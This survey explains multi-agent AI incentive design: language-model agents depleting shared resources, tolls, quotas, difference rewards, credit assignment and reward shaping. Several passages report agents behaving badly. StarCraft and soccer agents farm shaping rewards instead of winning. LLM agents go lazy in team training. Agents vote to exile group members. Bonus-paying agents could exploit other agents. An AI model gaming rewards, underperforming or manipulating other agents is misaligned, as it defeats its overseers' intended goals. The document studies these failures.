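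Bad forecasting probably explains more of this overuse than zero-sum reasoning does. When the models chose a harvest without group discussion, even the best of them picked a sustainable amount at most 30 percent of the time, and the models that did well on this test also kept the resource alive longer. Adding one sentence to each agent's memory, stating the most that every agent could harvest without shrinking the stock, raised average survival by four months. The reminder should have changed little if the agents had already understood this limit and exceeded it anyway.

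Conversation also helped, as overuse rose by slightly more than a fifth without it. But the agents' agreements were fairly fragile. When the researchers introduced a newcomer after three months with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare, GPT-4o's survival rate dropped from 53.3 to 33.3 percent. In some runs, the original four agents persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

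### An energy reserve and impatient agents

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, offer a better way to tell temptation from short-sightedness. Four copies of one language model each manage a household's electricity and draw on a shared reserve at night. The reserve holds up to $K = 60$ kilowatt-hours. When it contains $S$, it regrows each round by

$$rS\left(1 - \frac{S}{K}\right),$$

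which is largest, at $rK/4$, when the reserve is half full. (Heavy use also wears the reserve out and lowers $K$.) The households together need 11 kilowatt-hours per round from the reserve, and the researchers varied $r$ so that peak regrowth was above, equal to or below this need. Each agent's instructions were to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasted. They also warned that heavy use could reduce later capacity. The agents could not communicate or see one another's past withdrawals.

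The study measures how far below its most productive level the reserve ended each round, on average. A score of 0 means the reserve was never below that level, and 1 means it was always empty. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all scored at or very near 0 when regrowth could cover demand. When peak regrowth fell to 9.17, the scores ranged from 0.394 for GPT-5.4-mini to 0.576 for Grok-4.3, and the average reserve dropped below its most productive level within five to seven rounds. The study does not report survival rates.

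The agents could have avoided this by switching off flexible demand or contributing more of their daytime surplus. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed how a single planner would act for all four households, and the planner kept the reserve healthy in every condition. Even four computed agents that each optimized only for their own supply did the same, provided they weighted each round at least 95 percent as heavily as the one before. With a weight of 90 percent, they ran the reserve down about as far as the language models did.

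So in this environment, a patient, selfish agent would not have done best by depleting the resource. The models acted as if they were impatient, although they had been instructed to aim for continuity. The comparison is approximate because the computed agents could choose only fixed patterns of use. Still, it suggests that changing the incentives may do little for an agent that already has a reason to hold back and fails to act on it.

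### Lakes with laws

Rehm (2026) reused the GovSim lake in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* and let the agents govern it. After each harvest, five agents could discuss rules, write them as short Python programs, test them in a copy of the simulation and vote. The software carried out every rule that passed. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round and dropped out permanently if its catch and savings fell short.

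Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, for a total of 40 runs per condition. A run counted as a success if the community lasted 12 rounds and nobody starved, even if the community had exiled members.

| Lake | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|
| Steady yield of 50, need of 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Yield falls to 32.5, need of 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
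| Yield falls to 28, need of 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row is promising but uncertain, since it is no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. In the last row, good conservation could not have been enough to keep all five agents alive. A yield of 28 feeds exactly four, and an equal split of 5.6 each would eventually starve them all.

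The agents proposed laws that removed a member, but when the preview named the victim, such laws passed only 1.6 percent of the time across the three lakes. Rehm then put versions of one law from a run to a vote under controlled conditions. It passed 8 percent of the time when the preview showed who would be removed immediately, and 55 percent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Agents that write their own rules can evidently approve harsh ones whose effects they do not yet see.

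A common reserve of 100 units worked better than exile. It raised the success rate on the harshest lake to 27.5 percent, and ten of the eleven successful communities kept all five members. Extended reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem at length before it answers, raised the rate to the same level, but every success came from shrinking the group. That difference would matter a great deal to people who depended on an agent the group lost.

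### Whether stronger models do better

In the 2024 results, more capable models clearly managed shared resources better. Only some of the larger models in GovSim kept the resources from running out, and models that were better at finding a sustainable harvest were more likely to succeed. Later evidence is more mixed. Extended reasoning helped on the harshest lake in Rehm's study, but the success rate was still little more than a quarter. All three models in the energy study drained the reserve once it became scarce, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite other experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation.

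Comparing the 52.5 percent that Rehm's models achieved without laws with GPT-4o's 53.3 percent would be misleading, because only Rehm's agents could starve. Neither of the 2026 studies tested the most capable models of its time, and those might do much better. The energy results give some reason to doubt this, because the agents there failed to hold back even though they could see the shared reserve in every round.

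### A new road that slows everyone

Better forecasting would not eliminate congestion, as Wolpert and Tumer (2002) show in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* with a calculation for six travellers who each know exactly how long their journey will take.

Two routes lead from one town to another. Each consists of a narrow road, which costs every traveller $10x$ when $x$ travellers use it, and a wide road, which costs $50 + x$. One route begins with its narrow road and the other ends with it. If the travellers split evenly, each pays

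$$10 \cdot 3 + (50 + 3) = 83.$$

A new road then links the two routes in the middle, at a cost of $10 + x$. A traveller can now use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. This lowers the cost for someone travelling alone from 61 to 31. The table shows what happens as six travellers switch to this route one at a time.

| Travellers on first route, second route and shortcut | First route | Second route | Shortcut | Total cost |
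|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 0 | 83 | 83 | Unused | 498 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 82 | 93 | 81 | 524 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 92 | 92 | 92 | 552 |

The first traveller to switch lowers their cost from 83 to 81. This raises the cost of the second route to 93, so a traveller there can save 1 by switching too. Now four travellers use each narrow road and two use each of the others. The old routes cost $10 \cdot 4 + (50 + 2) = 92$, and the shortcut costs $40 + 12 + 40 = 92$. Nobody can gain by switching again, since any other route would cost them at least 93. Everyone's cost is 9 higher than before the road opened.

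This effect is known as Braess's paradox. Wolpert and Tumer use it to criticise shortest-path routing, in which an agent at each junction of a computer network sends its data along whichever path is best for that data. The first traveller to switch saves 2, but the three others now sharing the narrow road lose 10 each, while the two left on the wide road save 1 each. The others therefore lose 28 in total. A shortest-path agent in that traveller's place would count the 2 but not the 28, even with more accurate traffic reports.

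Adding capacity can reduce races between robots, since a second lift gives them less reason to push in, but extra capacity in a network can make everyone slower. If a hospital opened a connecting door between two delivery corridors, its robots might take longer on every round. Closing the door again would help at busy times but remove a useful shortcut at night.

### Tolls equal to the harm

A designer can instead make each agent count the cost it imposes on others. If $y$ others already use a road whose cost per traveller is $V$, one more user raises the total cost by

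$$(y+1)V(y+1) - yV(y) = V(y+1) + y\,[V(y+1) - V(y)].$$

The first term on the right is the new user's own cost. The second is the extra cost to the others, which is the toll to charge. For each other user, the toll is 10 on a narrow road and 1 on the other roads.

With three travellers on each old route, a traveller who stays put has a travel cost of 83 and pays 22 in tolls, for a total of 105. Taking the shortcut would mean a travel cost of 81 and 50 in tolls, for a total of 131, so nobody switches and the travel cost stays at 83. If one hospital owns all the robots, the toll is only a deduction in their reward functions and nobody pays any money. If the travellers pay real money, their total of 105 is worse than the 92 they had in the jam, unless the operator returns the money in a way that doesn't depend on the route they chose.

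The operator must know how cost rises with traffic and how many agents are on each road. A fixed toll needs less information but can easily be wrong. With six travellers, a toll of 3 on the new road keeps everyone off it. With four, the first to switch to the new road saves 11, so the same toll doesn't deter the switch, even though it raises the group's total cost from 288 to 296. With two, the new road does no harm, because both travellers can take it and each lower their cost from 61 to 52.

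The same principle applies to the lake. If catching an extra ton leaves 2 tons fewer next month, and the five agents will divide that month's stock evenly, the other four bear 1.6 tons of the loss. With a toll of 1.6, the agent that catches the extra ton is left with $1 - 0.4 - 1.6 = -1$, the same as a sole owner. But whoever sets the toll has to predict how the fish will breed and how the agents will share them.

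Wolpert and Tumer treat tolls as a special case of a broader solution, which is to replace each agent's goal with one that fits the group's result. One such goal is a difference reward, which is the group's score minus the score it would have had if the agent had taken a default action. They are wary of having a central manager dictate routes, because such control can be brittle and hard to extend to large networks.

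### Quotas and the need to measure

A quota limits use directly. For the GovSim lake, the right limit is 10 tons per agent per month, and the earlier table shows that a limit of 12 would be useless. Overestimating regrowth does similar damage. If the fish multiply by 1.9 each month instead of 2, five agents that each keep to 10 tons empty the lake in the fifth month.

Mistakes do much less harm when the quota is a share of the current stock. Suppose the agents may together take half of the stock in the lake each month. With the same mistake about regrowth, the stock shrinks by 5 percent a month and is still about 57 tons at the start of the twelfth month. However, someone must measure the stock every month, and agents must accept smaller catches when it falls.

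Quotas also need someone to count the catches and stop anyone who goes over the limit. They were the most common kind of law Rehm observed, at 46.6 percent of proposals, and about a third of them passed. The simulation automatically applied the ones that passed. A building shared by robots from several companies would need an independent record of what each robot used and a way to refuse service to any robot that had reached its limit.

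The agents can do some of the policing themselves. In the version of Harvest that Hughes and colleagues used, an agent could fine another 50 points at a cost of 1 to itself. Agents that learned only from apples and fines failed to conserve the apples. The researchers then changed the reward to

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j \ne i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0),$$

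where $r_i$ is agent $i$'s recent reward and $N$ the number of agents. The $\alpha$ term penalises an agent for falling behind the others, and the $\beta$ term penalises it for getting ahead. A single agent with the $\alpha$ penalty, among five, was enough to make the apples last, because it fined the agents that over-harvested. The group lost a huge number of points to fines in the process. For this method an agent must be able to see what the others earn, which rival companies might well refuse to reveal.

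### Agents that pay each other

Hughes and colleagues also introduced Cleanup, a game in which somebody has to work for the group because restraint alone is not enough. Waste keeps entering a river, and apples grow in a separate field only while the river is reasonably clean. An agent earns nothing for removing waste and cannot collect apples while it does so, so each agent does better by staying in the field while another cleans. If they all stay in the field, no apples grow. When all five agents had the $\beta$ penalty, two of them did most of the cleaning. This depended on nearly every agent having the penalty, because agents without it could exploit those with it.

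Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, let agents pay for such work. Each agent has its usual policy and also a payment rule, a neural network that looks at what the others do and gives each of them a bonus. The agents play an episode and update their policies on the rewards and bonuses they received. They then play again, and each agent adjusts its payment rule to increase

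$$(\text{its own reward from the game after the others have learned}) - \alpha \times (\text{the bonuses it paid}).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how heavily payments count. The second episode is essential because a bonus changes another agent's behaviour only after that agent has learned from it. Results were unreliable when the researchers simply gave ordinary learners an extra action for paying others.

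In Cleanup with two agents, one specialised in cleaning while the other collected almost all the apples and rewarded it for cleaning. Together they did almost as well as a central learner that controlled both. Without rewards of this kind, agents learned to clean but then competed for the apples. Late in training, however, the harvesting agent also rewarded shots that missed the waste, perhaps because its partner hardly ever missed by then and the rule for giving rewards no longer distinguished misses from hits.

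Someone who sets a toll has to know how much harm each action does. Here the agents learn by trial what a bonus achieves, but they need a lot of information about one another. Yang and colleagues first assume that each agent knows exactly how the others learn. In a version without that assumption, an agent estimates the others' policies from their behaviour, but still needs access to their observations and rewards. The bonuses also differ from ordinary money because their cost is counted only when training the payment rule, and isn't deducted from the reward that trains the payer's policy. Two companies would need a real system of accounts to make sure that a robot could pay what it promised.

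A recipient also cannot refuse a bonus, which is added directly to the reward signal that trains it. Yang and colleagues warn that an agent could misuse bonuses to exploit others, and they leave open how to prevent this. One of their tests, which paired an agent that could give bonuses with an ordinary learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, shows how such misuse might look. The ordinary learner came to cooperate while the other agent continued to act selfishly, and their combined reward was about −3, compared with −2 when both cooperate. In a shared building, one company's robot could similarly train another company's robot to give way at every doorway, making the wards that the second robot serves wait longer for their deliveries.

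## Rewarding the whole team at once

Tolls, fines and bonuses all correct rewards that start out separate. A hospital that owns every robot in the building can more simply use a team reward, which is one score for the whole group that every agent receives in full.

Scoring both robots on the total number of medicines that arrive on time removes their conflict at the lift, because a robot that makes the other late then lowers its own score by the same amount.

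With a team reward, an agent can't raise its own reward without raising everyone else's. The group's best outcome is therefore always an equilibrium, but worse outcomes can be equilibria too. Suppose a team of two robots scores 4 when they carry linen separately and 10 when they move a patient's bed together. If one goes to the bed alone, the bed doesn't move and the team scores 2 for the other robot's linen. When both carry linen, neither gains by changing its own policy, so they can stay at 4 indefinitely.

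Agents can also free-ride if working lowers their own reward and the designer divides the team's score among them. Suppose that in a fleet of 50 robots, each delivery adds 2 points to the team's score and subtracts 0.5 points from the reward of the robot that makes it, to account for battery use. If every robot receives the full team score, the robot making a delivery gains a net 1.5 points. If every robot receives the average instead, that robot gains 0.04 points and loses 0.5, so every robot does better by staying parked. An engineer might switch to averages just to keep the numbers small.

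### Fifty robots and one number

Even when every robot receives the full score, the score is hard to learn from in a large team. Suppose that in a team of 50, one robot's choice between two actions changes the score by 2 points, and each of the other 49 robots adds random variation with a standard deviation of 2 points because of blocked corridors, late orders and so on. If these variations are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of $2\sqrt{49} = 14$ points, seven times the effect of the robot's own choice.

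If the robot tries each action $n$ times, the difference between the two average scores has a standard error of $14\sqrt{2/n}$. For the 2-point effect to equal two standard errors, the standard error must fall to 1, which takes about 390 trials of each action. With one partner instead of 49, 8 trials would be enough. The number of trials needed grows in proportion to the number of other robots. Averaging the score over the team doesn't help, because it shrinks the effect and the noise equally.

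If each trial takes a shift and the hospital runs three shifts a day, testing both actions takes almost nine months. Training in simulation is much faster, but the calculation also assumes that the other 49 robots keep the same policies throughout. If all 50 are learning, the results of the early trials may be out of date before the last trials finish.

Credit assignment is the task of working out what each agent contributed to a shared result. Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) also find in *COSAC* that the variance of a shared learning signal grows linearly with team size. They compared training methods in a simulated game where agents act one after another, choose among four actions and receive a common reward. The plain team reward worked best with two agents, but with ten it lost about a fifth more reward during learning than their own method, which estimates each agent's contribution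 (0.125 against 0.102 on their scale). However, the team reward's loss rose only from 0.116 with two agents to 0.125 with ten, so the extra noise did less damage than the trial count alone might suggest.

### The agent that learns to do nothing

A team reward can also train an agent to do little. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues named this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017). It arises when one agent learns something useful before the other. The second agent's mistakes while experimenting hinder the first and lower the team's reward, so training discourages the second from experimenting.

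They illustrate this with a two-player soccer team that receives a reward for each goal, an example they credit to a 2016 thesis by Hausknecht. Suppose the better player scores on 30 percent of its shots and the weaker player on 10 percent. For each shot the weaker player takes in the other's place, the team scores 0.2 fewer goals on average. Training therefore steers the weaker player away from shooting, so it never gets the practice that might have made it just as good.

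This differs from free-riding, because the weaker player saves nothing by holding back. Leaving the shots to its partner is best for the team in the next match, but it hurts the team later, when the opponents have only one attacker to mark or the better player breaks down.

Sunehag and colleagues saw laziness when a single central learner controlled both agents. Agents that learned separately had a different problem, which was that they received points for things their partner did out of sight. To address both, the researchers trained a network to split the team's expected future reward into one part per agent,

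$$Q(h, a) \approx \sum_i Q_i(h_i, a_i),$$

where $h_i$ is what agent $i$ has observed so far and $a_i$ is its action. Training still uses only the team reward, but afterwards each agent simply picks the action with the highest value of its own $Q_i$.

On seven simulated two-player tasks, this worked much better than either central or separate learning. In one task the agents fetched objects through corridors, and the learned values mostly credited each delivery to the agent that made it. Laziness still appeared on the map with a single corridor, until the researchers had both agents use the same network weights. Whatever one agent learns is then available to the other, so it's harder for only one of them to become skilled. But the agents also can't easily specialise unless the designer gives each one a role.

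### Lazy language models

*Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports similar behaviour in a pair of language-model agents that solve mathematics problems. One agent plans and monitors the work, and the other is supposed to carry out the steps. An existing training method called ReMA rewards both agents for the final answer. After training, the second agent often wrote nothing or just summarised what the planner had written.

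The researchers measured each agent's influence by hiding one of its messages from the model and checking how much the next message changed. The second agent's influence rose slightly at first and then fell almost to zero. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, was 75.0 percent before training and 74.4 percent after, a difference of three problems. The loss of influence is therefore much stronger evidence of laziness than the drop in accuracy.

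Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to a detail of the training formula, which divided each conversation's update by its number of turns. If a two-turn and a six-turn conversation end with the same reward, each turn in the short one counts three times as much. Early in training, conversations with a lazy agent tended to be shorter, so the formula favoured them. The team reward alone therefore does not explain the problem.

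Removing the division helped but didn't eliminate the laziness. The researchers also rewarded messages that influenced later steps, and trained the second agent to discard its earlier work when restarting would help. With all three changes, average accuracy across seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 51.97 to 58.43 percent. A single trained model scored 55.08 percent, so the lazy pair had performed worse than one model. But rewarding influence has a risk, because a confident mistake can influence a partner as much as a good idea.

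### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

A difference reward keeps the group's goal but removes much of the noise. Let $z$ stand for the actions of all the agents, $z_{-i}$ for everyone's actions except agent $i$'s, and $c$ for a default action that the designer picks in advance. If $G$ is the group's score, agent $i$'s difference reward is

$$D_i = G(z) - G(c, z_{-i}).$$

Wolpert and Tumer call this the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

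The difference reward always ranks an agent's actions in the same order as $G$. To see this, suppose agent $i$ switches from action $a$ to action $b$ while the others stay the same. Then

$$\begin{aligned} D_i(b) - D_i(a) &= [G(b, z_{-i}) - G(c, z_{-i})] - [G(a, z_{-i}) - G(c, z_{-i})] \\ &= G(b, z_{-i}) - G(a, z_{-i}). \end{aligned}$$

The subtracted score doesn't depend on agent $i$'s action, so it cancels when we compare that agent's possible actions. The table applies this to robot A at the lift, with taking turns as the default.

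| What the robots do | A's original reward | Team reward | A's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take turns | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| A takes turns, B pushes in | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| A pushes in, B takes turns | 8 | 8 | −2 |
| Both push in | 4 | 5 | −3 |

In the two middle rows, either A or B pushes in while the other takes turns. A's team reward is 8 in both cases, so the reward alone doesn't show whether A behaved well. Under the difference reward, A always gets 0 for taking turns and a negative number for pushing in. The designer could equally use pushing in as the default. A would then get 2 or 3 for taking turns and 0 for pushing in, which gives the same ranking.

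With 50 robots the benefit is much greater. If the team's score is just the sum of the robots' contributions, the random variation from the other 49 appears in both terms and cancels completely. A single trial of each action would then show the 2-point difference.

This works only if both terms describe the same shift, with the same blocked corridors and late orders. If the hospital compared one shift with a separate shift in which the robot took the default action, it would be subtracting one noisy number from another. The standard deviation would rise from 14 to about 20, making the difference reward harder to learn from than the team reward.

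### Alignment and learnability

Wolpert and Tumer's theory sets two requirements for an agent's reward. The reward should be aligned, or "factored" in their terms, meaning that a change in the agent's own behaviour raises the reward exactly when it raises the group's score. The reward should also be learnable, meaning that it depends strongly on what the agent does and weakly on what the other agents do.

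Wolpert and Tumer point out that agents whose separate rewards add up to the group's score can still end up in a tragedy of the commons, where each pursues its own gain and the group's score falls. This happens at the lift under the original rewards.

A team reward is perfectly aligned, but it becomes less learnable as the team grows. In a team of 50, one robot's choice moves the reward by 2, while the variation from the other robots has a standard deviation of 14. A difference reward is just as aligned and usually far more learnable, though it can't always remove the influence of other agents. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that in general not every agent's reward can be both aligned and wholly independent of the others' actions. For example, if two robots must cover two wards, the right ward for one depends on where the other goes, so its reward must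 depend on that too.

The subtraction is harder when an action affects what happens later. If A pushes in at nine o'clock, that may change where B is at ten. Suppose the hospital replaced A's action with the default but kept B's actual movements for the rest of the shift. Those movements partly resulted from A's action, so the subtracted score would depend on it and the proof would fail.

Wolpert and Tumer propose replacing everything that A's action affected, including B's later movements, with fixed values. The resulting shift may be physically impossible, but the designer only needs to calculate a score for it, without predicting how the shift would really have gone. The designer must still work out what A's action affected, which can be hard in a busy building.

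### Routing data with difference rewards

Wolpert and Tumer tested these ideas in simulated computer networks of five to eighteen routers. An agent at each router chose where to send the traffic bound for a given destination. Its reward was based on how much all the traffic for that destination added to the network's total cost. This was a crude estimate of what the agent affected, and agents serving the same destination shared a reward, like a smaller team.

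The researchers compared these agents with shortest-path routing, which ignores the delays that a router's traffic causes to others. They tested both methods with and without extra links, because adding links can slow everyone down, an effect known as Braess's paradox. The table gives the average cost per packet in four of their tests.

| Network and traffic | Shortest path, original links | Shortest path, extra links | Difference reward, original links | Difference reward, extra links |
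|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootes, loads 2 and 1 | 8.07 | 10.40 | 8.07 | 7.88 |
| Hex, load 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |
| Ray, loads 2 and 2 | 143.6 | 124.4 | 143.7 | 126.9 |
| Ray, loads 4 and 4 | 165.4 | 197.7 | 166.0 | 165.6 |

Wolpert and Tumer report costs up to 32 percent higher under shortest-path routing, which matches the gap between 10.40 and 7.88 in the first row. Their results for lighter traffic on the same network imply a larger gap of 41 percent (8.35 against 5.93). In the third row, where the extra links helped both methods, the agents with difference rewards did slightly worse than shortest-path routing. The researchers attribute this mainly to their simple learning algorithm, which was slow to learn the traffic patterns of such a large network.

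In these tests, the learning agents also had help from a version with full knowledge of the network, which made about half of the routing decisions. The researchers used this help to imitate a better learning algorithm than their very simple one. Without it, the agents did worse than shortest-path routing on the Ray network, the one with the most choices to make.

The experiments show fairly well that an aligned reward can beat a selfish one. But they include no agents trained on the plain team reward, so they don't test whether the subtraction itself makes learning easier.

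### Estimating a score that never happened

Deshmukh and colleagues do make that comparison, building on a variant of the difference reward, also from Wolpert and Tumer, that subtracts the average score over the agent's possible actions instead of the score for one default action. If robot A pushes in half the time and B takes turns, the average is 9, so A earns 1 for taking turns and −1 for pushing in.

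One way to estimate each agent's credit without running anything twice is to fit a simple statistical model to the scores the team has already received. The model assumes that the team's score is a sum of separate contributions, one for each agent's action, so it can estimate what the team would have scored if one agent had acted differently. In a team of 16 where the true reward had this additive form, the error in each agent's estimated credit was 30 times smaller than under the team reward.

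The assumption matters a lot. In another test, two agents each picked one of four actions and scored only if their choices matched in a particular way, so neither agent's action had any value by itself. The additive model had a loss of 0.144 on the researchers' scale, worse than the 0.104 for the plain team reward. Adding a term for every pair of actions reduced the loss to 0.084. Estimating credit poorly can therefore be worse than not assigning it at all. Pair terms are harder to use in a fleet of 50 robots, which has 1,225 pairs, each with many combinations of actions, and some effects may involve three robots at once.

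Their results with language models are promising but less certain. Four agents planned, wrote, reviewed and finalised short computer programs, and the method reduced the reward lost during training by 61 percent compared with a team reward. Most of that gain came from a single task. Without that task, the reduction was 24 percent, and the method did better on four tasks, worse on four and the same on two.

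When agents communicate only in text, engineers can also go back to a saved point in the conversation, change one message and let the rest run again. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) show that this gives unbiased estimates of each message's value, provided the saved record contains everything that affects the outcome. When they ranked alternative messages by re-running each one four times, the rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on sixteen runs, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A neural network trained to predict the values reached only 0.29.

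Re-running takes time and money, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the cost grows with the length of the conversation and the number of messages. When Deshmukh and colleagues gave each method the same number of reward calculations, the re-running method learned more slowly than the plain team reward at every team size, because the extra runs left fewer training updates. In a two-agent mathematics team, however, Chen and colleagues' re-running method beat a team reward by 8.28 percentage points on MATH500. The method is probably more useful when scoring a result takes little computation, as with a mathematics answer.

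A simpler approach is to remove an agent and see whether the result changes. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* with a "Thinker" that drafts the reasoning and a "Solver" that writes the answer. The Thinker's reward is the pair's score minus the Solver's score alone, so it gets no reward on problems the Solver could have handled without it. The same test doesn't work for the Solver, because without it there is no answer to score.

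Compared with a team reward under one training algorithm, this method improved MATH500 accuracy by 1 to 2.2 percentage points for all four models tested. On a smaller set of competition problems, one model's accuracy fell from 57.5 to 45 percent. The method also used extra scoring runs, so some of the improvement may have come from the added computation. Chen and colleagues add that removing an agent measures the value of its presence, which can differ from the value of the particular message it sent.

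Giving an agent zero credit is appropriate when it only copies its partner, but could be a mistake when it serves as a backup. Suppose two robots carry the same emergency drug. On any shift when both arrive, removing either one would not change the outcome, so each has a difference reward of zero. If carrying the drug uses a little battery, training may lead one robot to stop carrying it, and the hospital will notice only when the other breaks down.

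A hospital can't rewind a shift the way engineers can rewind a conversation, so it would have to estimate the missing score from a simulation or a statistical model. Sunehag and colleagues considered difference rewards potentially impractical because calculating them requires knowledge of the state of the whole system. Difference rewards also require someone with authority over every robot, as a central allocator for the lift would.

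### When the group's score is wrong

A difference reward inherits any flaw in $G$, because it ranks each agent's actions in the same order as $G$. If $G$ is a proxy, better credit assignment helps every agent pursue the wrong goal more efficiently.

Suppose the hospital scores its 50 robots on the total number of deliveries per shift. A robot makes 6 deliveries if it serves the nearby wards, but only 2 if it serves a distant one. With nearby service as the default, its difference reward for going to the distant ward is −4. Under the plain team reward, a robot would need about 100 trials of each choice to detect that loss among the noise from the other robots. With an accurate difference reward, it would need only one trial of each, so the robots would abandon the distant ward much sooner.

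The original, individual rewards might have served those patients better. If the hospital had assigned each robot to one ward and scored it only on deliveries there, the distant ward would at least have kept its robot. The group score gives all 50 robots the same incentive to avoid that ward.

The hospital could instead score the fleet on the longest wait in any ward. This protects patients in the distant ward, but most robots can't change the longest wait on a given shift, so their difference reward would usually be zero. If the hospital penalized the wait in every ward, and the penalty rose more steeply as the wait grew, more robots would get a useful learning signal. The distant ward would still become the most valuable one to visit once its wait was long enough.

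## Extra rewards and game rules that agents turn to other uses

Robots that are penalized for every minute a ward waits get feedback to learn from on each shift. When a task's real reward comes late or rarely, engineers often add rewards for intermediate steps to provide similarly frequent feedback. This practice, called reward shaping, usually speeds up learning. But if an agent can collect the extra reward repeatedly, it may have no reason to finish the task.

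### Paying robots to touch the ball

In an often-retold case from robot football (soccer), the designers gave their agent a small reward for touching the ball because possession matters in the game. The agent learned to stay beside the ball and touch it as often as possible.

Some hypothetical numbers show why. Suppose a touch earns 0.1, a goal earns 1 and ends the episode, and training weights each step 0.99 times as heavily as the one before. A robot that touches the ball every second step forever collects

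$$0.1\,(1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots) = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 5.0.$$

A goal after 30 steps is worth $0.99^{30} \approx 0.74$. A robot that dribbles towards the goal also earns about 1.3 from touches on the way, but its total of roughly 2.0 is less than half of what it would get by never scoring.

Just before scoring, the robot can take 1 point for the goal or keep touching the ball, which is worth 5.0. Reducing the touch reward makes it choose the goal only if each touch is worth less than about 0.02. That limit depends on how much weight training gives to later rewards. If each step counts 0.999 times as much as the one before, the limit falls to about 0.002, so an engineer who wants the robot to plan longer attacks could bring the problem back without changing any reward.

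Now suppose four teammates each get 0.1 for their own touches. A player that waits in open space for a pass can expect at most 0.74, its reward when the team scores. If it joins one other player at the ball and gets half the touches, it earns about 2.5. Even a quarter of the touches is worth about 1.3. Every player's best response is to go to the ball, so all four crowd around it and nobody is free to receive a pass.

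A touch reward that is safe for one robot can fail for a team. With a reward of 0.015 per touch, a lone robot scores, because touching the ball forever is worth only 0.75. Suppose every player in a team of four gets 1 point for a goal. If one player carries the ball and the others spread out, the team scores after 30 steps. Each extra player at the ball takes an equal share of the touches and lowers the chance of scoring by 5 percentage points.

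| Players at the ball after one more joins | What the newcomer gains from touches | What the newcomer loses from fewer goals |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.098 | 0.037 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 0.049 | 0.037 |

Each player gains by joining, so all of them do. The chance of a goal is then 85 percent, and every player loses 0.11 as a result, more than the 0.049 that each newcomer gets from touches. All four would have done better by spreading out. The extra reward creates a social dilemma, since without it nobody would gain by going to the ball. It also creates a race for a fixed prize, because the number of touches stays the same however many players compete for them.

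### Extra rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe for a single agent. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might measure how close the ball is to the opponents' goal. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

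where $\gamma$ is the weight that training gives each step relative to the one before.

If $\gamma$ is 1, an agent that moves from a potential of 2 to a potential of 5 gains 3 points, and it loses 3 when it goes back. An agent that returns to where it started therefore earns nothing extra, whatever route it takes. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the agent gains 2.95 points on the move up and loses 3.02 on the move back. When the second step is discounted by $\gamma$, the agent loses about 0.04 points over the whole loop.

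That small loss doesn't bias the agent against circling, because over an endless run every policy loses the same total. Written out, the extra rewards are

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so the agent's return changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$. Because this depends only on the starting state, the agent's policies keep the same ranking. If an episode ends, nothing cancels the last potential, so the designer should set the potential of every final state to zero. Otherwise the agent can gain by finishing in a state with a high potential.

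According to the theorem, extra rewards of this form leave the optimal policies of a Markov decision process unchanged. Conversely, any extra reward of another form, apart from simple rescaling, can lead the agent to a worse policy in some environments, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Some of these other rewards are still harmless, such as the touch reward of 0.01 for the lone robot above.

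Ng and colleagues traced some well-known reward-shaping failures to rewards that were not potential-based. A touch bonus is one such reward, because the robot gains for touching the ball but loses nothing when the ball rolls away.

A team of agents found a similar loop in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. According to Dharna and colleagues, the designers rewarded damage to enemy units' health or shields. Some enemy units had shields that regrew, so the agents repeatedly damaged the shields and let them recover, even when they could have killed the units.

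A potential equal to the negative of the enemy's remaining health and shields would have removed that net gain. The agents would still have gained points for damage, but they would have lost them whenever a shield regrew.

### The same equilibria, but different outcomes

*Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2011) extended the result to several agents. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, potential-based rewards change an agent's return by the same amount whatever it does, so its best responses stay the same. An equilibrium is a set of best responses, so the equilibria also stay the same, however many agents receive these rewards. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) shows the converse, that extra rewards of any other form can change the equilibria in at least some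 games.

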